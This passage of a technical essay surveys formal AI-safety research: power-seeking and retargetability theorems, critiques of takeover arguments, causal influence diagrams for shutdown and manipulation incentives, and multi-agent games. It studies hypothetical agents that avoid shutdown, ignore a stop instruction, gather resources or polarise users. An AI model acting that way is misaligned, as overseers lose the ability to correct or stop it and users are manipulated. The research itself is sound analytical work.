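| 0, 10, 5 | Cherry | Ghost | Cherry or apple |
| 0, 5, 10 | Apple | Ghost | Cherry or apple |

The maximiser and the minimiser each pick a fruit in four of the six cases. The satisficer is certain to pick a fruit in two cases and equally likely to pick the ghost or a fruit in the other four, so it never favours the ghost. Turner and Tadepalli also describe a process without utilities. It reads a number from 1 to 6 and goes to the ghost only if the number is 1. Swapping 1 with any other number changes the result, so the process is retargetable. A process that goes to the ghost regardless of its parameter is not retargetable.

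The definition doesn't require full observation either, because f depends only on the parameter and the outcomes. The agent's information can affect how often it reaches each outcome, but the analyst doesn't need to model the agent's beliefs. However, Turner and Tadepalli say they don't see how to apply the theorem to POMDPs with infinitely many states.

### Montezuma's Revenge

Their main application is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps and collects treasure. The player can move up, down, left or right, or jump. If a process greedily maximises a reward for its first action, at least four times as many permutations lead it to choose one of the other four actions as lead it to go down.

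This need not have anything to do with survival. Turner and Tadepalli imagine that the player will die unless it goes down. A process retargetable over first actions would then tend to choose death, because most available actions lead to it. But a process retargetable over later consequences would tend to go down, because a living player can reach many more outcomes. The same distinction appeared in the pixel example, between utilities over actions and utilities over observations.

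The paper then considers what is on the screen after 1,000 steps. The player can reach many more screens by leaving the first room, since these include other rooms and different scores and collections of items. So if a planner maximises a reward that can depend on every detail of the final screen, most permutations favour leaving. The number of copies is at least the number of screens outside the room divided by the number inside, rounded down.

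Designers rarely assign a separate reward to every possible screen. *The More Power At Stake* warns that permuting a reward built from a few features may produce one that can't be built from those features. Turner and Tadepalli address this by requiring that the permuted parameters also be allowed. They consider an end-of-game reward that depends only on the player's keys, swords, torches and amulets, and permute the weights on these four items instead of the rewards of individual screens.

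Whether training is retargetable in this way depends on how well the algorithm explores. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, doesn't learn to leave the first room under any such reward, so changing the weights can't make it leave. Suppose a better algorithm can explore three more rooms. The player can get a key without leaving the first room, but must leave to get a sword. If training produces a policy that stays for the key, the paper infers that the key has a higher weight than the sword. Swapping the two weights would then send the player after the sword.

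Their example doesn't quite work for a perfect maximiser. All the weights are positive and the player can end up with both items, so an optimal policy would leave under every setting. The swap matters only for an imperfect learner that ends up with only one item. The authors also expect Go-Explore, an algorithm for games with rare rewards, to be more retargetable than DQN, because it can find distant outcomes and store how to return to them. They base this on what the algorithms can explore and describe their analysis as semi-formal. They also speculate that more capable training methods will generally be more retargetable, because a useful method must be able to train agents for many different tasks.

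### Which objectives to count

The theorem's conclusions depend on how the analyst divides up outcomes. In a comment on *The More Power At Stake*, a reader pointed out that splitting one outcome into two while leaving the others alone changes the ratios. Turner agreed, and replied that he had only the start of a theory of which changes leave the results intact. Splitting every outcome equally keeps the ratios the same. For example, if the agent could also set a light to on or off at the end, whether or not the image was frozen, there would be 2 frozen outcomes and 16 live ones, and the share would still be 8/9. But an analyst who knows one part of the world in more detail than another will list more outcomes for that part, and will wrongly conclude that most goals favour going there.

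Giving simple goals more weight than complicated ones can also change the result. One way to do this is to halve a goal's weight for every extra bit needed to describe it.

In the pixel example, a goal that rewards one particular live history generally takes about 98 extra bits to describe, because there are 2⁹⁸ such histories. Each goal has a weight of about 2⁻⁹⁸, so their combined weight is about 1. But the goal "the image never changes after the first flip" has a short description, and only the frozen history satisfies it. Its weight could therefore be similar to the combined weight of the others, and the advantage of 3.2 × 10²⁹ to one would disappear.

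Other simple goals could restore a preference for keeping control. For example, an agent that gains utility every time the image changes would avoid freezing it. The permutation argument can't show which kind of simple goal is more common. It shows only that for every goal favouring the frozen image, a great many others favour a live one. Weighting goals by simplicity can cancel that difference in numbers.

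### From a common preference to a catastrophic one

Thorstad criticises the use of these theorems to argue that artificial agents might disempower humanity. Showing that something would help with many goals doesn't show that agents would pursue it, because an agent usually has other goals too. Money would serve many of his own aims, for instance, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it. The argument for catastrophe also needs the stronger claim, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, that a wide range of intelligent agents would likely pursue certain values so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

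Thorstad argues that avoiding shutdown doesn't establish this claim. It might explain why an agent already trying to disempower people would be difficult to stop, but not why it would try in the first place. To connect the two, Turner and colleagues conjecture that when the discount factor is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Thorstad replies that an agent can put itself in a good position to achieve goals such as helping people or saving whales. He also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's argument that disempowering humans might reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer agents to interact with.

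*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* treats resources, information and cognitive enhancement as clear ways of gaining power to achieve goals. The permutation theorem alone doesn't establish this connection. To conclude that money is useful under most permutations, an analyst would have to show that the options available with money contain copies of those available without it. To conclude that people would be harmed, the analyst would also have to model the people. The agent is alone in the pixel example, so it takes nothing from anyone by keeping control of the image.

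The theorem also counts the permutations that favour keeping control without measuring how strongly they favour it. Suppose utilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. In the final-state version, the best of eight live images has an average utility of 8/9, against 1/2 for the frozen one, so keeping control adds about 0.39 on average. In the observation-history version, the best of 4⁴⁹ live histories has an average utility of almost 1, so keeping control adds about 0.5. The share of permutations that favour control rises from 89% to almost exactly 100%, but the average utility an agent would give up to keep control rises by only 0.11. Even if nearly all agents prefer to survive, many could still give up survival to avoid a moderate loss elsewhere. Thorstad's claim about catastrophe concerns how far agents would go to survive, which can't be inferred from a count of permutations.

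Thorstad uses his own values to illustrate his objection that permutations matter only if an agent could easily have ended up with them. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values would make him a robber, but he doubts he could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder as options would increase the number of criminal permutations without making him much more likely to commit a crime.

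Retargetability gives defenders a partial answer. If the parameter is a training reward, its permutations are settings that developers could choose, and a method that couldn't respond to different settings would be of little use. *What power seeking theorems do not show*, an earlier version of Thorstad's critique, also discusses the retargetability paper, and his point about permutations applies here too. Developers select a reward for a purpose and test the result. If a reward produces harmless behaviour, the theorem guarantees that many of its permutations would not, but it doesn't estimate how likely developers are to use one of those by mistake.

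Thorstad grants that training will sometimes produce unintended goals and that some will go undetected. He doubts that the errors will be large enough to cause a catastrophe, partly because language models understand moral considerations. He told GPT-4o that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible and asked whether it would infect every living person with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave moral reasons. This is evidence that the model recognises the problem when asked about it directly, but weak evidence of what a system would do during a long task. His objection shows that the theorem needs an account of training, but not that such an account would be reassuring.

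### Whether agents pursue their rewards

Turner later doubted that reward functions describe the goals of trained agents. In a note added to *The More Power At Stake* in May 2023, he called the post "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He wrote that reward functions are not goals and that real policies are not optimal. In many training methods, reward determines how a network's parameters change after it acts. The network may do well in training without learning to pursue reward, and may behave differently in new situations.

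The permutation argument for maximisers treats the utilities being permuted as the agent's goals, so it depends on the assumption he rejects. Retargetability does not require that assumption, because the parameter can be any input to training. Even if a reward shapes an agent's behaviour without becoming its goal, swapping two rewards could still make training produce an agent that seeks a different outcome. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that different reward settings would give a highly capable agent different internal goals, much as altering a person's reward circuitry would presumably change their priorities.

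But the swap might not have that effect. If training tended to produce agents that follow fixed rules of conduct, changing the rewards attached to distant outcomes might make little difference to what they do. Training would then not be retargetable over those outcomes, and the theorem would not apply. The effect of a swap on a maximiser follows from the definition of maximising, but the effect on a trained network depends on how the training method responds to different rewards, and the theorem assumes that response.

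## Reading incentives from causal diagrams

A causal influence diagram can help show what an agent with a particular goal would want to know or influence. A designer who has already chosen an objective usually needs this information, and counting permutations doesn't provide it because it only shows how many goals favour an action.

The diagram has no cycles, and the agent maximises the sum of the utility nodes. Arrows into chance and utility nodes show direct effects, while an arrow into a decision, called an information link, shows that the agent knows the variable's value when it decides. Recent work such as *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) keeps this convention. Decision analysts first used influence diagrams to help people choose well, but Everitt and colleagues use them to predict the behaviour of systems trained on a known objective.

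Under partial observation, a hidden variable is a node with no arrow into the decision, so the analyst doesn't have to compute beliefs or find a Markov state. If the agent forgets an observation, the analyst leaves out the arrow from it to later decisions. If the objective depends on the past, arrows run from earlier variables to the utility node. The division into states, which was a major problem for POWER, matters less. Splitting shutdown into a million states with the same utility changes neither the arrows nor the best attainable utility. Many conclusions follow from the arrows alone, without probabilities.

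### One morning at the pump

Suppose the pump is equally likely to be sound or worn, and the operator decides once, in the morning, whether to run it or repair it. Running the pump produces 10 units if it is sound and 1 if it is worn. Repairing it takes part of the day and leaves time to produce 6. A gauge shows the true condition 80% of the time. The operator's pay equals the output. Running the pump also makes noise, which doesn't affect the pay.

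The diagram has arrows from condition to gauge, from gauge to decision, from condition and decision to output, from output to pay, and from decision to noise. When the gauge reads "sound", running the pump earns 8.2 on average, so the operator should run it. When it reads "worn", running the pump earns only 2.8, so the operator should repair it, which earns 6. With this policy, the expected pay is 7.1.

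To define incentives exactly, Everitt and colleagues add functions to the diagram. Each variable other than the decision is a function of its parents (the nodes with arrows into it) and its own random term. The policy π is the function for the decision. To calculate the effect of an intervention, written do(X = x), the analyst replaces X's function with the constant x and recomputes everything downstream. D_x(ε) is the decision the agent would make after this intervention if the random terms had the values ε.

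### Blocked and open paths

Analysts use a test called d-separation to tell from a diagram's arrows whether one variable can carry information about another. Three nodes are enough to show how it works.

| Graph | Example | Middle variable unknown | Middle variable known |
|---|---|---|---|
| X → W → Y | Condition → gauge → decision | Open | Blocked |
| X ← W → Y | Gauge ← condition → output | Open | Blocked |
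| X → W ← Y | Coin 1 → "the coins match" ← coin 2 | Blocked | Open |

In the last row, W is called a collider. Two fair coins are independent, but anyone who knows that they match can infer one from the other. A collider also opens when one of its descendants (a variable it affects) is known.

A longer path is open only if it is open at every node. A set of known variables d-separates X from Y if it blocks every path between them. X and Y are then independent, given those variables, in every model with that graph. The operator can learn about the output from the gauge because the path through the pump's condition is open. If the operator could see the condition directly, that path would be blocked, and even a perfect gauge would be useless.

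### Four kinds of incentive

The value of information of X is the difference that an information link from X makes to the best attainable expected utility:

max_π E_π[U] with the link X → D, minus max_π E_π[U] without it

U is the sum of the utilities. X can't be a descendant of the decision D, because adding a link from X to D would then create a cycle. The graphical criterion requires that, given D and its other observations, an open path connects X to some utility node downstream of D. The criterion is sound because X is worthless in every model with that diagram if there is no such path. It is also complete, since whenever the path exists, X is valuable in at least one model with that diagram.

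Completeness doesn't follow from d-separation alone, since X may change the probabilities of different utilities without changing the best decision. Everitt and colleagues note that Nielsen and Jensen's attempted proof in 1999 overlooked this. For every diagram that passes the test, their own proof constructs a model in which X is valuable. Suppose the agent knows whether two coins match and earns 1 for correctly naming the side the second landed on. The first coin doesn't affect its pay, but seeing it raises the expected pay from 0.5 to 1, because the agent can then work out the second.

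A response incentive holds for X if every optimal policy responds to X, meaning that for some value x and some random terms ε,

D_x(ε) ≠ D(ε)

The criterion for response incentives uses a reduced diagram, which leaves out the information links that can never be useful. A response incentive on X is possible only if this reduced diagram has a directed path (one that follows the arrows) from X to the decision.

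Everitt and colleagues apply this to the university that predicts applicants' grades. In their diagram, race affects which high school a student attends, and the school affects the student's education and grades. Gender has no effect on grades. The program sees both the school and the student's gender, but only the school helps it predict grades, so there can be a response incentive on race but not on gender. A response incentive on race means that every optimal policy is counterfactually unfair, because changing an applicant's race would change some predictions. If the university hides the school from the program, the response incentive disappears. Race then has value of information, because the program would predict better if it knew an applicant's race. When the program could see the school, knowing the applicant's race would not have improved its predictions.

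An overseer may want an agent to have a response incentive on the instruction to stop. If the diagram doesn't admit one, at least one optimal policy ignores the instruction.

The value of control of X is what the agent could gain by also choosing how X behaves. It is positive if

max_{π,g} E_π[U_g] > max_π E_π[U]

where g is any new function for X with the same inputs as the old one. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) cites an older description of it as the most that a decision maker should pay a wizard to control the variable optimally. The criterion is a directed path from X to a utility node in the reduced diagram. An agent may therefore value control over something that it has no means of influencing. The 2019 paper argues that an incentive to control a variable should apply only to variables downstream of a decision.

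The instrumental control incentive adds this requirement. Suppose the agent has observed o and follows an optimal policy π. The analyst asks what would happen if X took the value that it would have had under another decision d, while everything else responded to the agent's actual decision. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if this changes expected utility under every optimal policy:

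E_π[U_{X_d} | o] ≠ E_π[U | o]

A diagram admits such an incentive exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node.

For the pump, the four definitions give the following results.

| Variable | Value of information | Value of control | Response incentive | Instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | 0.9 | 2.9 | Yes | No |
| Gauge reading | 1.1 | 0.9 | Yes | No |
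| Output | Undefined | 2.9 | No | Yes |
| Noise | Undefined | 0 | No | No |

An operator who knew the condition would earn 8 on average, which is 0.9 more than with the gauge. Without the gauge, the operator does best by repairing every time, which earns 6. Controlling the gauge is worth as much as knowing the condition, because the operator would make the gauge accurate. Controlling the condition is worth more, because the operator would always keep the pump sound.

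An instrumental control incentive excludes side effects, as the row for noise shows: every optimal policy makes noise on some mornings, but only as a side effect. This distinction matters for the recommender system that earns clicks. Suppose a calm post leaves users mild and earns 5 clicks, while a polarising post leaves them heated and earns 8. If users had stayed mild, the polarising post would earn only 4. The system chooses the polarising post, and it has an instrumental control incentive on users' opinions because 4 of the post's 8 clicks depend on changing them.

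Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. The polarising post then scores 4 and the calm post 5, so the system chooses the calm one. The predictions must not include the effect of earlier posts on the user. Path-specific objectives develop this idea of removing one route to utility. But if users with mild opinions already preferred polarising posts, the redesigned system would still show those posts and make opinions more extreme, even though it would have no incentive to change opinions.

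### Why the arrows must be causal

An appendix to the 2021 paper shows that a diagram can give the correct probabilities but misrepresent the incentives. It compares two diagrams of a situation in which a decision affects X and X affects utility, one of which lacks the arrow from X to utility. Both can give the same probabilities for all the variables under every policy, but only the diagram with the arrow shows that X has value of control and an instrumental control incentive.

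Suppose an agent decides whether to burn a unit of fuel, which always produces one unit of heat. The heat adds 1 to the agent's utility and burning the fuel subtracts 2, so the agent does best to burn nothing and get 0. An analyst could draw an arrow straight from the decision to utility, with −1 for burning and 0 for not burning, and the diagram would fit all the data. But it would imply that heat is of no use to the agent, although an agent that could have heat without burning fuel would get 1.

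The direction of an arrow also matters. Suppose an agent bases its decision on a barometer reading that always matches the air pressure. Pressure causes the reading, so a change in pressure would change the decision, and there can be a response incentive on pressure. If the analyst instead draws the arrow from the reading to the pressure, the probabilities stay the same but the response incentive disappears.

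Some earlier definitions of a causal influence diagram allow these mistakes because they require arrows to be causal only downstream of decisions. The mistakes don't affect value of information, because it depends only on probabilities. The other three concepts involve interventions, so records of the agent's behaviour may not be enough to identify them, however many policies it has tried. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in *Incentives from a causal perspective*, likewise report that some incentives can be inferred only from a causal model. Designers know how the parts they built affect one another, but causal knowledge about users' opinions is harder to get.

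Even a correct graph shows only which incentives are possible. The analyst needs numbers to find out which ones exist and how strong they are. Everitt and colleagues also note that causal relationships that change over time are hard to express in such a diagram.

### From one decision to many

Everitt and colleagues prove their criteria for diagrams with a single decision. Such a diagram can represent a program that makes one prediction, but an agent that acts repeatedly has to be modeled as making a single decision before the criteria apply.

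One way is to treat the choice of a whole policy as a single decision. The agent in the tiger problem would then choose a rule such as "listen until one side has two more reports than the other, then open the door on the side with fewer". All the reports come after this choice, so their value of information is undefined, even though the agent gives up reward to hear them. Similarly, a shutdown signal that arrives partway through a task can't have a response incentive, because it can't affect a choice made at the start. This holds even if the agent would stop at the signal under every optimal policy. Instrumental control incentives remain meaningful, since the choice of policy affects later states and, through them, utility.

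The other way is to fix the rules for later decisions in advance, which turns those decisions into chance nodes. *MONA* (2025) analyses each action of a multi-step task separately, using the criterion for instrumental control. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent can have incentives to control all later states and rewards, because directed paths run to them from its current action. The paper's alternative training method gives the agent an immediate reward and an approval reward for each action. An agent trained this way has incentives to control those two rewards and the state its action directly produces, but not the later states and rewards.

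This approach can hide how one decision depends on another. Suppose the operator has no gauge but can pay 1 to test the pump before choosing whether to run it. If the analyst assumes the operator will repair the pump whatever the test shows, the test lowers the expected pay from 6 to 5. If the analyst assumes the operator will act on the result, the test raises it to 7. The operator therefore appears to have a reason to test the pump only under the second assumption.

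### Soluble diagrams

When an agent makes several decisions, the best rule for one may depend on the rules for the others. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) calls this strategic reliance, a term it takes from Koller and Milch's work on games. Decision A relies on decision B if changing only the rule at B can make an optimal rule at A suboptimal. Mechanised graphs show this kind of dependence with arrows between the rules.

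A diagram is soluble if its decisions can be put in an order such that the agent can choose each rule optimally without knowing the rules at earlier decisions. An analyst can then solve the last decision first and work backwards. van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, use a definition based on d-separation. They give each decision Dᵢ an extra parent Πᵢ, which stands for the rule at that decision. The diagram is soluble if, for some order of the decisions,

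Πⱼ ⊥ U(Dᵢ) | Dᵢ, Pa(Dᵢ) for every j < i

The symbol ⊥ means "d-separated from", U(Dᵢ) is the set of utility nodes downstream of Dᵢ, and Pa(Dᵢ) is the set of observations available at Dᵢ.

Perfect recall guarantees solubility, but it isn't necessary. A Markov decision process stays soluble even if the agent forgets everything except the current state, because that state blocks the paths from earlier rules to later rewards. If the agent sees only part of the state and remembers only its latest observation, the diagram is usually insoluble. For example, an operator who can't see the pump's condition and has forgotten when the pump was last repaired needs to know what policy it has been under to estimate its condition.

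The test can also fail for an agent that remembers only its belief state, because d-separation uses only the arrows, which don't show that the belief state contains everything the agent needs. The diagrams also give each decision its own node, which assumes that the agent knows which decision it faces. This assumption is false for an absent-minded agent.

### Removing useless links

In a soluble diagram, the analyst can remove an information link if the observation is d-separated from the utility nodes downstream of the decision, given the decision and its other observations. Removing the link doesn't lower the best attainable utility. It may make another link useless, so the analyst repeats the test until no removable links remain.

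Suppose a messenger and a guesser share a payoff, as a single agent acting at two times would. Both see a coin. The messenger writes a note, the guesser reads it, and they earn 1 if the guesser names the coin correctly. At first, the link from the coin to the messenger passes the test, because the coin affects the payoff. But the guesser can also see the coin, so the note adds no useful information, and the analyst removes the link from the note to the guesser. The messenger's decision now has no effect on the payoff, so the analyst can also remove the link from the coin to the messenger.

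The order of removal doesn't matter, because every order leads to the same final diagram. Nilsson and Lauritzen introduced the procedure in 2000 and proved that the links it removes have no value. Van Merwijk and colleagues proved the converse for observations of chance variables. If a link from a chance variable survives in a soluble diagram, the observation has positive value in some model with that diagram, so no test based on the graph alone can do better for such observations.

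The proof is harder than with one decision because a later decision can make an earlier one unnecessary, as the guesser's decision does to the messenger's. The proof therefore has to reward later decisions for using what earlier ones provide. Suppose there are also two hidden random bits. The messenger chooses position 1 or 2, and the note now shows the guesser that position and the bit in it. The guesser then names a position and a bit. The pair earn one point if the named bit is correct for the named position, and another if the named position matches the coin (1 for heads, 2 for tails).

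A messenger who sees the coin can reveal the right bit, and the pair earn 2. A messenger who can't see it reveals the wrong bit half the time. When that happens, the guesser does best to name the matching position and guess its bit, which earns 1.5 on average. Without seeing the coin, the pair therefore average 1.75, so seeing it is worth 0.25 to the messenger. For larger diagrams, van Merwijk and colleagues build a tree of such tasks, one for each information link used in the argument. Working backwards, they show that each decision must pass on what it observes, until the decision in question can do well only by observing X.

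The theorem excludes observations of the agent's own past decisions. Suppose an agent chooses heads or tails twice and earns 1 if the choices match. The earlier choice affects the payoff directly, so the link from it to the later choice passes the test. But the agent gains nothing by remembering the earlier choice, because it can plan to choose heads both times. Some optimal policy never randomises, and an agent following such a policy can work out its earlier choice from the policy, unless that choice depended on something it no longer knows.

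### When a past decision is the only record

*Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) gives an example of that exception. An agent sees a coin at its first decision but not at its second, and it earns 1 if the second decision matches the coin. If the agent can observe its first decision when making the second, it can record the coin's side in the first and copy it in the second, which earns 1. Otherwise it has to guess, which earns 0.5 on average. Remembering the first decision is therefore worth 0.5, although that decision has no direct effect on the payoff.

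The diagram is insoluble. The second decision should repeat the first if the first copies the coin, and reverse it if the first names the opposite side. In terms of d-separation, the first decision is a collider between its decision rule and the coin, so observing it opens a path from the rule through the coin to the payoff. Putting the decisions in the opposite order doesn't help, because the best rule for the first decision also depends on whether the second will repeat or reverse the first.

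An analysis that fixes one rule and improves the other can completely miss the value of remembering. If both rules are "always heads", the agent earns 0.5. Changing either rule alone doesn't help, but changing both can raise its earnings to 1.

The best available test for insoluble diagrams comes from Lee and Bareinboim (2020). The analyst looks for an ordering of the relevant variables that satisfies three requirements:

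1. The outcome must be independent of the rules for the decisions in question, given those decisions, the observations they keep and any other decisions that these determine.
2. Each observation that the agent keeps must be independent of earlier rules, earlier dropped variables and certain hidden factors, given the earlier decisions and kept observations.
3. Each decision must come after its causes and before its effects.

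If these requirements and one further condition hold, the dropped observations are worthless. Nobody yet knows whether this test is complete, so an observation that fails it may still be worthless in every model with that diagram.

Carey and colleagues prove that the first requirement is necessary in a wide class of diagrams. Their theorem applies when every decision can affect the outcome, every observation is informative about the outcome given the decision and its other observations, and the first requirement fails, in a suitably strong form, for every observation in the diagram. Under these conditions, any observation can be valuable in some model, including one of a past decision. The assumption must cover the whole diagram because, as in the messenger's case, one observation may be valuable only if there is a reason to pass the information on at later decisions.

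To prove this, Carey and colleagues must stop the agent from getting the same information by another route. If the right answer is a single bit, for instance, another decision made with access to that bit can pass it on, and the observation loses its value. Their models prevent this by using bit strings too long for the other routes to carry. The theorem therefore shows that the observation can be valuable, but perhaps only in a model whose variables take many more values than those in the system under study.

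The second and third requirements remain open, as do the further condition and the completeness of the whole test. Any diagram without cycles has an ordering that meets the third requirement by itself, so the difficulty is satisfying it together with the second. Carey and colleagues describe a diagram in which noise can hide an observation from the agent's other decisions. The agent earns up to 10.99 with the observation and at most 10.95 without it. But when they add two more decisions to the diagram, the agent can earn 11 without the observation. The added decisions carry the missing bit in encoded form, and the final decision recovers it by combining them. This shows only that this way of making the observation valuable fails in the larger diagram. The observation may still be valuable in another model of that diagram.

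### The other three concepts

In 2022, van Merwijk and colleagues listed value of control, response incentives and instrumental control incentives in settings with several decisions as subjects for future work. Nobody appears to have proved a complete multi-decision criterion for any of the three yet. The closest attempt is *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), whose current version outlines how response and instrumental control incentives, but not value of control, might extend to several decisions. It also outlines an extension for impact incentives, which concern the variables that an agent will affect whether or not it means to.

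The single-decision criterion for instrumental control can't be applied unchanged to problems with several decisions. In the original game with the messenger, a directed path runs from the messenger's decision through the note and the guesser's decision to the payoff, so under the criterion there could be an instrumental control incentive on the note. But the definition requires the effect to hold under every optimal policy, and in every model with that diagram, some optimal policy ignores the note because the guesser can see the coin. A criterion for several decisions would at least have to remove the useless links before looking for paths.

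An analyst can still rule out incentives. If no directed path runs from a decision through X to utility, that decision can't affect utility through X, whatever rules the agent follows elsewhere. If no directed path runs from X to a decision, the decision can't respond to X. If none runs from X to utility, controlling X has no value. These arguments hold regardless of how many decisions there are or what the agent remembers. When such a path exists, the analyst can't tell whether the incentive is possible without the numbers in the model or a theorem that nobody has yet proved.

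## Incentives when other agents respond

An analyst can treat another agent as a chance node in a causal influence diagram as long as that agent keeps the same decision rule. But agents with their own goals often change their rules when they learn that someone else can see or do more than before. An observation that would help an agent if the others kept their rules can therefore leave it worse off once they respond. The main argument for a game-theoretic account of incentives is that such responses can reverse the analyst's conclusions. An agent's incentive to observe something then depends on which equilibrium the agents are in and on what each of them knows about the others.

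### Guessing the colour of a card

Suppose a card is equally likely to be red or black. Player 1 guesses its colour aloud, and then player 2 guesses. If they name the same colour, each gets 2, even if both are wrong. Otherwise the player who is right gets 6 and the other gets nothing.

If neither player can see the card, player 2 gets 2 for repeating player 1's guess. He gets 3 on average for naming the other colour, because he is then right half the time. So he names the other colour, and each player gets 3 on average.

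Now suppose player 1 can see the card and player 2 knows it. If she names the true colour, he does best to repeat it, and each gets 2. No equilibrium gives her more, because if he ever contradicted her, she would do best to tell the truth every time, and he would then do better to stop contradicting her. Seeing the card therefore lowers her payoff by 1.

If player 1 sees the card in secret, player 2 still contradicts her, so she tells the truth and gets 6. Seeing the card is worth −1 to her if he knows she has seen it and +3 if he doesn't.

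Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel (2021), in *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games and a Partial Converse*, describe this game when both players see the card and when neither does. They credit it to *Positive value of information in games* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 2003), which gives conditions under which extra information leaves every player at least as well off. That paper cites *On the value of information in a strategic conflict* (Kamien, Tauman and Zamir, 1990), which studies an outsider, called a maven, who has information that matters to the players of a game. Kamien, Tauman and Zamir measure the value of this information by the outcomes that the maven can make the game's only Nash equilibrium by sharing it.

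The following table gives the expected payoffs, with player 1's first, when both players know who can see the card.

| | Player 2 can't see | Player 2 can see |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 can't see | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Player 1 can see | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

If player 2 can see the card, he always names its true colour, so player 1 gets 2 when she is right and nothing when she is wrong. Seeing the card is then worth +1 to her. The value of an observation can therefore change sign depending on what another player observes.

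If both players could openly choose whether to look, player 2 would never lose by looking. Player 1 would then want to look as well, and in every equilibrium each would get 2. Both would be better off if neither could look. When player 2 can't see the card, player 1 would give up as much as 1 in payoff for a blindfold, but only if he could check that it worked.

### Multi-agent influence diagrams

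Daphne Koller and Brian Milch introduced multi-agent influence diagrams (MAIDs) in 2001. In a MAID, each decision node and each utility node belongs to one agent, who maximises the expected sum of its own utility nodes. An agent's policy consists of a decision rule for each of its decisions. A set of policies π is a Nash equilibrium if, for every agent i and every alternative policy π̂ⁱ,

E[Uⁱ | πⁱ, π⁻ⁱ] ≥ E[Uⁱ | π̂ⁱ, π⁻ⁱ]

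Here Uⁱ is the sum of agent i's utilities and π⁻ⁱ stands for the other agents' policies.

The dependence between decision rules that mattered for solubility also arises between agents. One rule is strategically relevant to another if changing the first can make the second suboptimal. The d-separation test is the same as for a single agent, except that it considers only the utilities of the agent who uses the second rule.

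In the card game, the card's colour and both guesses affect both payoffs, and player 2 hears player 1's guess. If player 1 can't see the card, her rule isn't relevant to player 2's rule. Her rule affects his payoff only through her guess, which he already knows, and he can't learn anything about the card from it.

If she can see the card, there is also an arrow from the colour to her guess, which makes the guess a collider between her rule and the colour. Player 2 hears the guess, so the path from her rule through her guess and the colour to his payoff is open. He therefore needs to know her rule to decide whether to believe her.

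Player 2's rule is relevant to player 1's in both versions, because player 1 guesses first and player 2's guess affects player 1's payoff. If player 1 can't see the card, an analyst can solve player 2's decision first and then player 1's. If player 1 can see it, each player's best rule depends on the other's, so the analyst has to look for rules that are optimal together.

In a single-agent diagram, adding an information link never lowers the best attainable utility, because the agent can ignore the observation. Player 1 can also ignore the card, but doing so doesn't restore her payoff of 3. As long as player 2 expects her guesses to be informative, he repeats them, so she gets 2 whatever she guesses.

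### Mechanised graphs and causal games

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* makes these dependencies part of the model. Its mechanised graphs add a parent to every node of a MAID. A decision's added parent represents its decision rule, and any other variable's added parent represents the probability distribution of that variable given its other parents. The graphs also add arrows to each decision-rule node from whatever the agent needs to know when choosing that rule.

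When player 1 can see the card, the mechanised graph has arrows in both directions between the two players' rules. An arrow also runs from the card's distribution to player 2's rule, because the odds affect how much he should trust her. Player 1 doesn't need those odds if she knows his rule, since she sees the colour. Each player's rule depends on their own payoffs, but not on the other player's payoffs once the other player's rule is known.

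These arrows depend on whether agents must make good decisions even after observations that have probability zero. Strategic relevance requires this. An ordinary best response may do anything after such observations, so an agent also has to know which observations can occur. This adds arrows to some graphs.

The original diagram has no cycles, but the mechanised graph may have them, so it can have several solutions or none. To find the solutions, the analyst specifies which rules each agent might choose, given the other rules and the distributions. If each agent makes one decision and plays a best response, the solutions are the Nash equilibria. A game has at least one Nash equilibrium if every agent has sufficient recall, but may have none otherwise.

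A causal game is a MAID whose arrows remain causal whatever policies the agents follow. This requirement has the same purpose as for a single agent, but in a game the effect of an intervention also depends on when it happens.

### Before and after agents choose their policies

A pre-policy intervention happens before the agents choose their policies, and they know about it when they choose. In the mechanised graph, it changes a rule or a distribution, which can change the other agents' rules. A post-policy intervention comes after they have chosen, so they can't adapt. To predict the effect of a pre-policy intervention, the analyst changes the game and then finds its equilibria. For a post-policy intervention, the analyst finds the equilibria of the original game and then applies the intervention. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* distinguishes the two by what the agents know when they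 decide, not by the order of play.

Suppose neither player in the card game can see the card, and the analyst intervenes so that player 1 always names the card's true colour. If this is a post-policy intervention, player 2 keeps contradicting her, so she gets 6 and he gets nothing. If it is a pre-policy intervention, he repeats what she says and each gets 2.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) explains the distinction in terms of repeated play. In its example, a mouse stands between two squares on icy ground. With probability 0.75 it ends up on the side it chooses, and otherwise it slips to the other. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so the mouse finds it 70% of the time by choosing right.

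Now suppose the cheese is on the right with probability 0.1 instead. If this change lasts for many rounds, the mouse can learn to go left and still find the cheese 70% of the time. If the change comes after the mouse has finished learning and lasts only one round, the mouse still goes right and has a 30% chance of finding the cheese. Kenton and colleagues treat the lasting change as an intervention on the mechanism and the one-round change as an intervention on the outcome.

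The same distinction gives two versions of the value of information. Let π* be an equilibrium of the original game and π† an equilibrium of the game in which agent i openly observes X. If the other agents keep their old policies, the value of observing X is

max over πⁱ of E[Uⁱ | πⁱ, π*⁻ⁱ], minus E[Uⁱ | π*]

where πⁱ may depend on X. This is never negative, because agent i can ignore X and keep its old policy. If the others adapt, the value is

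E[Uⁱ | π†] − E[Uⁱ | π*]

which can be negative. For player 1 in the card game, these values are 6 − 3 = 3 and 2 − 3 = −1. A statement about her incentive to see the card needs to specify which one it means.

Some agents may learn of a change while others don't. *Causality and Strategic Reasoning* (Fox, 2024) gives the example of a supply chain in which one firm's production fails. The effect on the chain depends on how the other firms respond and on which of them know about the failure.

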